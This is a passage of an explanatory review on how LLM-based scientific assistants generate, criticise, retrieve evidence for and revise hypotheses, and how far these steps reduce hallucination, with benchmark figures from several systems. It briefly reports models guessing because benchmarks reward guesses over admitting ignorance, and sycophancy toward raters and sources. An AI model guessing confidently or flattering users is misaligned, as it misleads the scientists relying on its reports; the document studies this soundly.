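# How LLM-based scientific assistants generate, criticise and verify hypotheses, and how well this reduces hallucination

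## What the loop does and what counts as a hallucination

An LLM-based scientific assistant is software that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to help with research. Some assistants find and summarise papers. Others propose hypotheses. A scientist asks, for example, which approved drugs might work against a particular leukaemia, and gets a list of candidate answers with reasons and citations. LLMs also produce hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that no source supports, written in the same confident prose as everything else. Most hypothesis-generating assistants therefore follow a first draft with further steps. They look up papers, find fault with the draft, rewrite it, compare it with rival drafts and, where they can, run a test.

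### What a hypothesis is, and why a wrong one can look right

*A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in defining a hypothesis as a tentative explanation or prediction, worded so that an observation could show it to be false. An assistant's output nearly always includes an argument as well, so it makes sense to define a hypothesis here as a proposed, testable answer to a research question, together with the reasons for it.

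Generating hypotheses from published research predates language models. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson suggested a link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which fingers and toes lose blood flow in the cold. He ran no experiment but combined two separate bodies of research, and he called the unnoticed connection between them "undiscovered public knowledge". In his method, one literature connects A with B, another connects B with C, and no paper connects A with C, so the hypothesis is that A and C are linked. For example, if some papers report that fish oil (A) reduces the thickness of blood (B), and others report that patients with Raynaud's syndrome (C) have unusually thick blood, then fish oil might help those patients. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later built a program, ARROWSMITH, that searches two unconnected sets of articles for B terms.

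The "perhaps" matters. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false: the oil's effect on the blood may be too small to help anyone, or thick blood may be a symptom of the condition and not a cause. He and Chen (2025), in *From Reasoning to Learning*, put the general point in logical notation. Given observations o₁ to oₙ, the task is to find a hypothesis h such that

h ⊨ (o₁ ∧ o₂ ∧ … ∧ oₙ)

which reads: if h is true, all the observations follow. The implication runs from the hypothesis to the observations and not back again. Their example is a wet floor. A leaking pipe would explain it, and so would a spilled glass of water, and the wet floor alone does not settle which. (Real hypotheses seldom entail their observations this strictly. Most only make them more likely, which loosens the connection further.) So a hypothesis can fit every known fact and still be wrong, and a fluent model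 can turn out a great many that fit.

A model can also get the facts themselves wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each returned a believable title, and none had the right title or the right year. Their explanation starts from a comparison between writing and judging. A model that wrote only valid statements would in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so its errors in writing cannot be much rarer than its errors in telling the two apart. The bound they prove is

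err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model generates an error, and err_IIV is its error rate when judging whether statements are valid, on a test where half are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is usually small after initial training. For somebody's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the date never appeared in the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is valid, so err_IIV is close to one half and the bound approaches 1. As a rule of thumb for facts like this, which follow no pattern, if a fifth of them appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from initial training can be expected to get at least a fifth of them wrong.

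Scientific premises contain many such facts. For example, the concentration at which a compound halves the growth of one cell line may appear in only one table of one paper. Further training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing improves a model's score. Asking for a hypothesis probably makes guessing more likely, since a blank answer is no use to the person who asked.

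*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations alongside this one. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that every LLM will hallucinate on at least one possible input. And when developers train models on human ratings, the raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. These explanations suggest that an assistant's designers should plan to catch errors rather than count on a model that makes none, though they don't imply that hallucination is equally common everywhere.

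### Five faults

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, define hallucination as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. For hypotheses that is a little too broad to work with, because it lumps together errors that need quite different remedies. A narrower definition is a statement that a model presents as fact and that is false, or that the available or cited sources do not support. Suppose an assistant proposed the fish-oil hypothesis today. It could go wrong in five ways:

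1. An invented source. The assistant cites a study of fish oil and blood thickness that does not exist.
2. A real source that does not say what the assistant claims. The study exists, but it measured cholesterol.
3. An unsupported step in the reasoning. Both papers exist and the assistant reports them correctly, but it then moves from "Raynaud's patients have thick blood" to "thick blood causes the attacks", which neither paper shows.
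4. False novelty. The assistant presents the idea as new, and Swanson published it in 1986.
5. A well-supported hypothesis that turns out false. The sources are real, the reading is accurate, the argument is careful, nobody has proposed the idea before, and patients who take fish oil do no better than patients who don't.

Someone with access to the literature can find an invented source, a misread paper, a gap in an argument or an earlier publication of the same idea. Only a hypothesis that is well supported but false needs an experiment to expose it.

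Some of the faults that a reader can find are much easier to catch than others. *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology* (2026) describes a system that proposes explanations for changes in microscope images of cells. A short program rejects any hypothesis whose references do not match items in the model's prompt, and the system then tries again, up to three times. This check stops invented references, but it cannot detect when the model misreports a real item, because the program compares only identifiers and not what the items say.

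Whether a well-supported but false hypothesis counts as a hallucination depends on how the model words it. Saying that fish oil "may relieve" Raynaud's syndrome is a legitimate conjecture even if a trial later refutes it, but stating as established that it "relieves" the syndrome is a hallucination. An assistant that never hallucinates could therefore still propose mostly false hypotheses.

Whether sources support a hypothesis, whether it is new and whether it is true are separate questions, and the answers can occur in almost any combination. A hypothesis with invented citations may happen to be true. *Transforming Science with Large Language Models* (Eger, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a language model proposed that people in collectivist cultures engage in more conspicuous consumption than people in individualist ones. Social scientists found the idea potentially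 new and counterintuitive because earlier research suggests that collectivist cultures discourage displays of wealth. This counts in favour of the idea's novelty and against its support, but it doesn't test whether the idea is true.

Published papers can only partly support a new empirical hypothesis, because the hypothesis goes beyond the existing evidence. If known facts strictly entailed it, nobody would need an experiment. Mathematics is different, because a proof settles a theorem however new the theorem is. In the empirical sciences, checks against sources therefore apply mainly to a hypothesis's premises. A checker can look up whether fish oil thins the blood, and a system can compute a score for groundedness, the share of a hypothesis's individual claims that retrieved evidence supports. A checker cannot look up the central claim in the same way, because a paper that established that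 claim outright would mean the hypothesis was not new.

### The loop

The procedure that most of these assistants share fits in three lines. Call the research question q, the draft after t rounds hₜ, and the feedback on that draft fₜ:

h₀ = M(q)

fₜ = C(q, hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = M(q, hₜ, fₜ)

M is the model that writes, and C is whatever supplies the criticism. M writes a first draft from the question alone, C comments on it, and M writes a new draft from the question, the old draft and the comments. The commenting and rewriting repeat until a stopping condition is met.

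Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop this form for general writing, coding and arithmetic tasks, with one model as both writer and critic and no extra training. Their program stops after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in their experiments) or when the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough. It keeps earlier drafts and comments in the prompt to help the model avoid repeating mistakes. The feedback has to be specific. For example, if a program is slow because it uses a loop to add the numbers from 1 to n, the feedback should identify that loop and recommend the formula n(n+1)/2 instead of just saying "improve the efficiency".

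Scientific versions of the loop mostly change its inputs. *Large Language Models for Automated Open-domain Scientific Hypotheses Discovery* (2023), an early LLM hypothesis generator, sends comments on validity, novelty and clarity back to the module that proposes hypotheses. Earlier work used such comments only to discard bad hypotheses. *EvoIdeator* (2026) starts from a research question paired with a literature review. *MAIL* (2026), a system for chemistry, keeps the question and its background survey fixed and adds retrieved literature in each round.

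A second look by the same model may help because checking should be easier than writing. *EvoIdeator* explicitly argues that verifying that a proposal contains a concrete test plan is easier than inventing the proposal. Kalai and colleagues' bound suggests a limit, though. When a model cannot tell true from false, as with the birthday it never saw, a critic made from the same model has no more information than the writer had, so the loop needs something from outside the model. The bound supports this limit only by analogy, because the yes-or-no test in its proof is a cut-off on the model's own probabilities, not a written critique.

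The usual approach is retrieval, which means finding documents or database entries and giving them to the model as evidence. In the common method, which Eger and colleagues describe, software splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the query in the same way, then gives the model the question and the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.

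A critic is a model, or a separate call to the same model, that finds faults in a draft. An LLM judge scores or compares drafts in place of a human expert. Real systems blur these roles. In *EvoIdeator*, one model does both jobs. It marks the draft pass or fail on each item of a nine-item checklist, and for every failure it identifies the offending passage, describes the problem and suggests an edit.

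An external check is a test whose result does not depend on a language model's judgement, such as an experiment, a program run or a proof checker. In *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025) discuss Lean, a language for mathematical proofs whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. They warn that a language model often translates the ordinary words into Lean, and that if it makes an error, the compiler checks the wrong statement.

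### One complete system: Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist combines most of these parts. The preprint came out in February 2025, and the paper appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026). *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a team of agents. Each agent is Gemini 2.0 with its own instructions and access to tools such as web search. The paper's running example is the search for the biological mechanisms of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles.

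A scientist states the goal in ordinary language. The system turns it into a plan that lists preferences, constraints and the criteria for a good hypothesis. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe. A Supervisor agent keeps a queue of tasks and chooses which of six specialised agents runs next.

The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web for papers and builds on its summary of them, simulates a debate among experts, or chains together intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true. The Reflection agent then acts as a peer reviewer. It first does a quick review without a search to discard hypotheses that are plainly flawed or not new, then gives the rest a full review with a literature search.

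Another review, "deep verification", comes closest to checking for unsupported steps. The agent breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions and judges each one in isolation. If one fails, the agent decides whether the hypothesis depends on it or whether a later revision could fix the problem.

Reflection's reviews feed back to all the other agents. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and scores them with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Hypotheses near the top get a debate of several turns, and the rest get a single comparison. The Proximity agent calculates how similar the hypotheses are. Ranking uses these results and tends to pair similar hypotheses. The results also reveal duplicates.

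The Evolution agent takes the leading hypotheses from Ranking and writes new ones based on them. It may read further to fill a gap, combine two ideas, simplify one, or deliberately explore a different direction. It never overwrites the originals. Each new version has to enter the tournament like any other hypothesis, so a flawed revision cannot automatically replace the idea it came from.

The Meta-review agent summarises the common points from all the reviews and debates, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round. Gottweis and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 90% of reviews mention that a candidate ALS drug has trouble getting from the blood into the brain. The summary is meant to ensure that every later review covers this problem. The system does no retraining during the run, so it carries information from one round to the next only as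 text. At the end, the same agent writes an overview of the best hypotheses for the scientist, who chooses what to test. The scientist can also add ideas and reviews during the run.

In the loop's notation, Generation and Evolution make up M, Reflection and Meta-review make up C, and Ranking decides which drafts get another round. The verdicts inside the loop come from a language model, apart from the scientist's contributions and optional tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Laboratory experiments come after the loop. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the system inherits the underlying model's tendency to hallucinate. They also point out that it relies on open-access papers and has access to few negative results, so it can miss earlier work behind a paywall or failed experiments that were never published.

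### What the surveys claim

Surveys present retrieval and repeated criticism as remedies for hallucination. Alkan and colleagues call factual accuracy one of the most pressing problems in LLM hypothesis generation. They recommend retrieval from scientific databases to reduce hallucination, and simulated peer review among agents to evaluate and refine hypotheses. Eger and colleagues write that retrieval-based systems mitigate hallucinations by tying answers to passages that a reader can inspect, and they count iterative refinement among the main strategies for generating hypotheses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, also describe grounding in outside knowledge as a way to reduce "plausible but unsupported proposals". They are more cautious about how well these methods work, and report a persistent trade-off among novelty, feasibility and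 factual reliability across hypothesis-generation benchmarks.

As stated, the claim is hard to assess because "hallucination" can cover several of the five faults at once. Retrieval might well stop a model from inventing sources but leave it just as likely to misread real ones. A critic might fix the reasoning in a draft without detecting that the idea was published ten years earlier. The following sections test the claim for each step of the loop separately.

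## Retrieving evidence before and during generation

Retrieval systems automatically search for relevant evidence and add it to the model's prompt. Given the right table, a model can correctly report the concentration at which a compound halves a cell line's growth, even if it never learned that value. The answer may still be wrong if the search misses the table, the model misreads it, or the table itself contains an error.

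Early hypothesis generators used simple searches. SciMON (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023) takes a short description of a research problem, retrieves ideas from earlier papers and has a model build on them. ResearchAgent (Baek and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single paper, follows its citation links and adds concepts that often occur alongside the paper's own in the wider literature. Later systems do much more to select what the model reads.

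### From a question to a page of evidence

A research question usually makes a poor search query. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenScholar* that the search service of Semantic Scholar, a free index of papers, handles long, question-like queries badly, so their system first has a model turn the question into keywords. In the chemistry system *MAIL*, the model rewrites the background as causes and effects, extracts chemical terms (including some that the text only implies) and joins them with AND and OR. For the fish-oil example, the result might be ("fish oil" OR "omega-3") AND ("blood viscosity" OR "blood thickness").

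Keyword search then ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The usual formula is BM25:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t,d) · (k + 1) / [ f(t,d) + k · (1 − b + b · |d|/L) ]

The sum runs over the terms t in the query q. f(t,d) is how often the term appears in document d, |d| is the document's length, L is the average length, and k and b are constants the designer sets. IDF(t) is larger for rarer terms. A match on a rare gene name therefore raises a document's score more than a match on the word "disease", the tenth mention of a term adds less than the second, and long documents get no unfair advantage for containing more words.

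BM25 matches exact names well but handles synonyms badly, so a search for "thick blood" can miss a paper that only uses "viscosity". Embedding search, described in the previous section, compares lists of numbers that represent meaning. It would probably find that paper, but it can also return passages on the right subject that lack the needed fact.

OpenScholar, a literature assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, uses both kinds of search. Its designers split 45 million open-access papers into 250-word blocks and attached the paper's title to each block, producing more than 230 million passages. For each question, the program retrieves the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It adds the ten most-cited papers that Semantic Scholar returns for each keyword, and ten results from a web search restricted to academic sites.

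That is too much to put in a prompt, and much of it is irrelevant. The first search has to be fast, so it encodes the query and the passages separately. A second program, the reranker, reads the query together with each candidate passage and scores the match, which is slower but more accurate. OpenScholar's reranker has 340 million parameters, which is tiny compared with most LLMs. The system keeps at most three passages from any one paper, gives some weight to citation counts, and puts the top ten passages in the prompt, or five if one paper should be enough to answer the question.

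Reranking improved citations much more than it improved the correctness of answers. Asai and colleagues tested this by removing the reranker and measuring the effect on 100 computer-science questions. They scored citations with F1, which combines the share of statements needing a citation that have a supporting one with the share of citations that are relevant and needed. Citation F1 fell from 47.9 to 28.2 for their own small model and from 39.5 to 22.9 for GPT-4o, while correctness fell by 1.7 and 5.3 points.

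*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, a literature agent from the research organisation FutureHouse that uses an LLM for reranking. The agent runs a keyword search, splits the papers into chunks and selects up to 30 chunks using embeddings. An LLM then summarises each chunk in relation to the question and scores its relevance. Only the highest-scoring summaries go to the model that writes the answer, along with details such as the journal and citation count.

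This step raised accuracy significantly when a strong model did it, but when GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama 3 70B did it, accuracy fell below that of a version without the step. It seems that a weak model can discard the passage that contains the answer. FutureHouse reports that the choice of embedding model made little difference once an LLM did the reranking.

### Searching again

A first search can only use the words in the question, but a draft, or even a poor list of results, gives the system better material for the next search.

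PaperQA2's agent can change its search keywords after seeing how many relevant papers it found. It can also look through the papers that a useful paper cites and those that cite it. In the best runs, it made about 1.3 searches per question and followed citations about once every two questions. Skarlinski and colleagues found that a version that always searched, read and answered in that order was significantly less accurate. Following citations significantly increased how often the system found the right paper, but the gain in correct answers was less certain (p = 0.069).

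OpenScholar searches again only after it has written a draft. The model writes up to three comments on its own answer. If a comment identifies missing content, such as results for another type of task, the model also writes a search query, then rewrites the answer using both the old and new passages. With GPT-4o as the writer, removing this feedback stage lowered citation F1 from 39.5 to 31.0. With the small trained model, removing it raised citation F1 from 47.9 to 50.2. The ablation removed the rewriting and the extra search together, so it can't show which of the two helped GPT-4o.

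### Fewer invented papers, still some wrong ones

The clearest effect of retrieval is fewer invented sources. Asai and colleagues asked models without retrieval to answer research questions and list the titles of the papers they relied on. Of the titles GPT-4o listed, 79% in computer science and 95% in biomedicine did not exist. OpenScholar's small model invented none, largely because the system cites numbered passages already in its prompt and so has little opportunity to make up a paper.

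Whether the real paper supports the sentence is another matter. The same small model that invented nothing had a citation F1 of only 47.9 on the computer-science questions. (The measure is probably too strict: it checks one sentence at a time, and some sentences without a citation had support from a citation next to them.)

PaperQA2 did better on a different test. Skarlinski and colleagues had it write 240 encyclopaedia-style articles about human genes. Experts then graded a sample of statements from these and the matching Wikipedia articles, without knowing which were which. Sources supported 86.1% of PaperQA2's cited statements and 71.2% of Wikipedia's. Of PaperQA2's 23 unsupported statements, 12 contradicted their sources, overstretched them or had no support in them. Ten were probably right but cited the wrong source, and one was trivial.

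More recent agents show a similar pattern. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested agents on unanswered research questions and let them search ten biomedical databases. They invented only about 0.7% of 4,863 citations, but roughly 15.9% of the real ones pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. A judge from a different model family put the rate of unsupported citations at 10.6%, so the estimate is imprecise, but both figures are far above the rate of invention. Of the five faults in the previous section, retrieval nearly removes the first, invented citations, but leaves a good deal of the second, real citations that do not support the claim.

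Developers have built newer systems on both agents since these measurements. *Nature* accepted the OpenScholar paper in early 2026, and Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes later systems built on OpenScholar, including DR Tulu, which searches in several steps to write longer reports. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to PaperQA2 that also reads figures and tables, from a collection of more than 150 million papers and patents. It reports accuracy gains of 15% to 45% over PaperQA2 on the developers' own benchmark.

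Reading figures matters because some findings appear only there. When the developers of AlphaFold2, the protein-structure model, removed a component that many people considered essential, accuracy fell only modestly. This result appears in one panel of one figure, and the paper's text does not mention it. A system that reads only text would miss it and could easily base a hypothesis on the component's supposed importance.

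### Papers or a knowledge graph

Evidence can come from a knowledge graph as well as from text. A knowledge graph stores facts in the form "A, relation, B", such as "drug X inhibits gene Y". A program matches the terms in a question to entries in the graph, follows the links between them and writes out what it finds as sentences for the prompt. A path with several links is called a multi-hop chain. For example, "fish oil lowers blood viscosity" and "blood viscosity is high in Raynaud's syndrome" form a two-hop chain, which is Swanson's ABC method in another form.

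A graph makes it easy to combine facts from papers that never cite each other, and a chain takes up much less of the prompt than ten passages do. But a fact stored this way usually loses its conditions. For example, "Drug X inhibits gene Y" may hold only in mouse cells at a very high dose, and the graph often leaves out the dose given in the original paper. A mistake in extracting the fact also carries over into every chain that uses it.

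A program can also search a graph for facts that are missing. Choi (2026), in *ShadowMiner v1*, describes a system that extracts facts from AI papers, merges different names for the same concept, and applies four rules. One of them looks for a method that researchers have never tried on a dataset that similar methods use. For a method m, a dataset D and a task T, it reports a gap when

addresses(m, T) and not evaluated-on(m, D), and at least two other methods both address T and are evaluated on D

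Another rule looks for a task that similar methods address but m does not. A third adapts Swanson's linking. If several methods that use the same dataset address a task that m has never addressed, m might be worth trying on it. The last rule collects limitations that are reported for at least two methods or tasks but not reported as solved by any method. The system adds each gap to the prompt as a one-line hint.

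A gap in the graph is weak evidence, though. A paper that the system did not collect may already have filled it, which is one reason some systems search the literature again to judge novelty. Researchers may also have left the combination untried because it makes no sense.

Choi used a backdated test to see whether the hints helped, generating hypotheses from literature up to a past date and checking them against papers published later. Across three topics, later papers matched 13 of 36 hypotheses generated with the hints and 13 of 32 generated without them. The difference is well within chance (p = 0.70), but the samples are too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. In a separate comparison, adding the numbers of the source papers to each hint also made no significant difference.

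### What retrieval did for accuracy in TruthHypo

The citation experiments test whether sources support a text. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents TruthHypo, a benchmark that comes closer to testing whether a hypothesis is true. The model receives two biomedical terms, such as a chemical and a gene, and has to predict how they are related.

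The answers come from PubTator 3.0, a knowledge graph that software extracts from biomedical papers. Xiong and colleagues split it by date. Papers from before 2023 could serve as evidence, and relations from papers published after the start of 2024 supplied the answers. They removed any later pair that the earlier part of the graph already linked and kept only relations that more than one paper reported. They then added pairs with no recorded relation, to test whether models would hallucinate one. The final set has 2,024 pairs: 1,209 of a chemical and a gene, 268 of a disease and a gene, and 547 of two genes. For each pair, the model chooses between no relation and two kinds of relation, which roughly mean that one term increases or decreases as the other increases.

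Each model answered in four settings: from memory alone, with papers that BM25 retrieved from the PubMed database, with multi-hop chains from the graph, and with both papers and chains. These are the percentages of pairs for which it chose the right answer:

| Model | Memory alone | With papers | With graph | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.8 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.9 |
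| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0 | 54.8 | 60.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 | 44.8 | 43.7 | 39.6 |

With this many pairs, chance alone can shift a score by about two points either way, so giving GPT-4o only the papers or only the graph may have had no effect. The gain of about five points from giving it both is probably real and amounts to roughly 100 more correct answers. Llama-3.1-70B did best with the graph alone. The smallest model did worse when given both, but its score was already not much better than the 41% it would get by always choosing the most common answer for each type of pair.

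The benchmark's other measure, also an F1 score, covers only whether the model correctly says that some relation exists. For chemicals and genes, answering "related" every time would score 80.0. GPT-4o scored 80.7 from memory, 79.5 with papers and 88.7 with the graph. Yet its accuracy on the same pairs fell with the graph, from 66.2% to 63.9%. Since it had become better at spotting that a relation existed, it must have got the direction of the relation wrong more often. Perhaps a chain can show that a chemical affects a gene but not whether it raises or lowers the gene's activity. With both papers and the graph, accuracy on these pairs rose to 69.3%, which would fit the idea that papers supply detail the graph leaves out.

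I would be cautious about the graph's advantage, since the same graph supplied both the evidence and the answers.

 'No relation' also means only that the graph records none. Nobody has necessarily looked for one, so a model that marks such a pair as related may turn out to be right. The task is narrower than real hypothesis generation too, because the benchmark supplies the pair and the model only has to name the relation. (The same paper introduces KnowHD, a checker for the claims behind each answer, which a later section covers.)

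All four models date from 2024, so the harm that extra evidence did to Llama-3.1-8B is probably weak evidence about the models people would choose now. Running the same pairs on current models would not settle the question, because the 2024 papers that contain the answers may be in their training data. Newer tests measure other things. *OpenBioRQ* scores citations, and Choi's backdated test, which used a model from December 2025, compared prompts with and without gap hints but did not test the effect of adding papers. A survey of 6,749 scientists (described in a later section) found only marginal gains from retrieval.

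### MAIL: a new search for every draft

*MAIL*, from August 2026, has the model search for papers as it revises its hypothesis. The model writes each new query from the background, its current draft and its own feedback on that draft. If the feedback is that a mechanism is vague, the next search can look for papers on that mechanism. The first of three rounds searches papers from before 2015, the second from 2015 to 2020, and the third from 2021 to 2023. Each query returns five records from each of three databases. In each round the model picks two papers, summarises the useful finding in each and explains how it could help the hypothesis. A running summary of earlier picks stays in the prompt.

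The test used 51 chemistry papers. Each method received a paper's research question and a short background survey, and an automatic evaluator scored how closely its hypothesis matched the paper's main idea. All methods used GPT-4o as the generator. *MAIL* averaged 3.69, compared with 3.15 for MOOSE-Chem, the next best method, and 2.17 for SciMON. These scores measure rediscovery of a published idea, so a good hypothesis that differs from the paper's would score badly. They also don't measure how many of a hypothesis's claims are supported.

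In the ablation, the average fell to 3.03 without feedback, 2.59 without repeated rounds, 2.35 without the component that gives the model context, and 2.29 without the step that adjusts the prompts. It is unclear how much of the drop to 2.35 came from losing the retrieved papers, because *MAIL* calls the context component "context-aware prompts" in one place and "context-aware retrieval" in another.

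A worked example makes the role of retrieval even harder to judge. The target paper described a robot that optimises light-driven reactions by combining a continuous-flow reactor, real-time monitoring and Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing the next experiment. *MAIL*'s first draft proposed a flow reactor with microwave heating and scored 1.3. The second added Bayesian optimisation and scored 3.0, and the third scored 4.4. But the background survey in the prompt had already recommended both flow reactors and Bayesian optimisation, so no search was needed to find them. Microwave heating stayed in all three drafts, although it appears in neither the survey nor the target hypothesis.

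### How retrieval goes wrong

Retrieving more evidence can make answers worse. With *MAIL*, the average score rose from 2.95 with one paper per query to 3.69 with five, then fell to 3.01 with ten. Asai and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 8B, which can accept far more text than they gave it. Its answers improved between five and ten passages and then got worse, and its citation F1 eventually dropped to about 10. Llama 3.1 70B and a version of the 8B model trained for the task stayed at around 40. The *MAIL* result came from GPT-4o, so the problem is not confined to small models. Developers can detect it by varying the number of passages, including zero, on questions with known answers. A better reranker, a stronger reader or task-specific training can then help.

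Retracted and irreproducible papers are harder to notice, because a hypothesis can cite them accurately and still rest on a false premise. Such a hypothesis would score perfectly on the citation measures above. PaperQA3 looks up whether a paper has been retracted or comes from a predatory journal and gives the model this information. White and colleagues say this counters a "sycophantic tendency to believe all sources". *Medea*, an agent for finding treatments, scores each paper for relevance and type of study before it writes a synthesis. Neither check can identify an irreproducible paper that has not been retracted.

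A system can also search for studies that contradict a claim. Skarlinski and colleagues had PaperQA2 compare claims from 93 biology papers with the rest of the literature. The system flagged an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper, and experts confirmed 70% of them. In one case, a paper stated that a gene variant had a positive effect on brain structure in people with schizophrenia, but a later paper found that the variant's effects on the brain increased the risk of schizophrenia. An assistant that retrieves only the earlier paper cannot detect that its claim is disputed.

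Paywalls cause errors that are harder to notice. OpenScholar's own collection contains only open-access papers, and for other papers it finds on the web it can add only the abstract. Expert reviewers noticed that it sometimes cited outdated or less representative work, which could be due to paywalls or to poor ranking. Abstracts are a poor substitute for the full text when details matter. The questions in PaperQA2's main benchmark, for example, all have answers that appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. A university can connect an assistant to the journals it subscribes to. Otherwise, the assistant can mark which papers it read in full, so that a scientist knows which premises rest on an abstract.

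Failed experiments often leave no paper to retrieve. If no source links a drug to a disease, the link may be untested, or several laboratories may have tested it and found nothing. Neither Choi's gap rules nor TruthHypo's "no relation" pairs distinguish these two cases. The problem may become apparent only when a specialist reads the proposal and remembers that the idea failed. Clinical trial registries record some unpublished failures, and a scientist can give the system a list of known dead ends before it starts. I don't see a complete software remedy.

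Retrieved papers can also narrow what a model proposes. He and Chen's survey describes a biomedical experiment in which adding more worked examples to the prompt made hypotheses correct more often but less novel. Worked examples are only loosely comparable to retrieved evidence, but *MAIL*'s microwave heating seems to show the same narrowing. The idea appears to have come from the first batch of papers and been elaborated in later rounds rather than reconsidered. To test for this, a designer can run the same question several times with different sets of papers and see whether the central idea changes with them. Having the model write some candidates before it searches, and keeping them alongside the later ones, would provide alternatives that the first search did not shape.

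## Criticising and revising a draft

A model given the right papers can still write a poor hypothesis. The draft may have a gap in its reasoning, claim more than its sources show, or propose a test that could not distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. Most assistants therefore pass the draft to a critic and then revise it. For the fish-oil hypothesis, a useful critic would identify the unproven claim that thick blood causes the attacks, and the next draft could propose a trial that measures both blood viscosity and the number of attacks.

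The critic can be the model that wrote the draft or a different one, and it can work from memory or use a search engine and other tools. Its instructions can be an open request for comments or a checklist. Some systems criticise the plan before work begins, while others criticise the finished draft. The new version can replace the old one or compete with it. Designers must also decide when to stop revising.

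### Can a model correct itself?

In the simplest version, one model writes the draft, criticises it and revises it. *Self-Refine* introduced this loop and reported that it improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. Revision helped with tasks such as rewriting a review to express the opposite opinion, but it barely changed scores on school maths problems. For 94% of those problems, ChatGPT's feedback on its own answer was that everything looked good.

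Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) replied with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, in which they asked models to review and revise their answers without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. They pointed out that several earlier studies reporting success had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which kept models from changing answers that were already right. This method can't be used on open research questions because they have no answer key. They also found that one of *Self-Refine*'s gains disappeared once the first prompt stated the task's requirements in full.

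Some simple arithmetic shows why revision can do harm. Suppose a share p of first drafts is right. One round repairs a wrong draft with probability r and spoils a right one with probability s. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) · r − p · s

A reviser that corrects half of all wrong drafts and introduces errors into 6% of right ones would raise accuracy by 22 points if half the first drafts were right. If 90% were right, it would lower accuracy slightly, because there would be few errors to correct and many right answers to get wrong. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on the maths problems, so changing even a small share of its right answers to wrong ones was enough to lower its score.

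Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no convincing evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. Self-correction could work where checking is unusually easy, where reliable outside feedback is available, such as an error message from a program, or where developers have trained the model on many corrections.

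In December 2025, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues reported large gains from self-criticism without an outside checker, in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They tested it mainly on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Accuracy rose even though the prompts already contained many worked examples. They saw similar gains on two other kinds of planning puzzle.

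These results are fairly compatible. Blocksworld has short, explicit rules, such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it, so a critic can check a plan move by move using only the facts it is given. Checking the answer to a maths word problem mostly means solving the problem again, and the same misreading can easily happen twice. The models may also explain part of the difference, since the planning study used models about a year newer than those Huang and colleagues used.

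A model can check some parts of a scientific draft by reading it carefully, such as whether a proposal includes a control group or whether its conclusion goes beyond its stated premises. Checking whether a compound really inhibits a gene requires evidence from outside the text, and a critic without tools has no more of that than the writer had. Self-criticism should therefore help more with unsupported steps in the reasoning than with false premises.

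### Designing the critic

Using a different model as the critic may help when the two models make different mistakes, but it does little if both learned the same wrong fact. The experiments in this section provide more evidence about what a critic should do than about which model to use.

One way to measure a critic is to give it a published paper and count how many known weaknesses it finds. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, did this with 2,700 papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. For each paper, the known weaknesses were the limitations its authors admitted and those reviewers raised in public. The researchers removed the limitations the authors had admitted from the text before the models read it.

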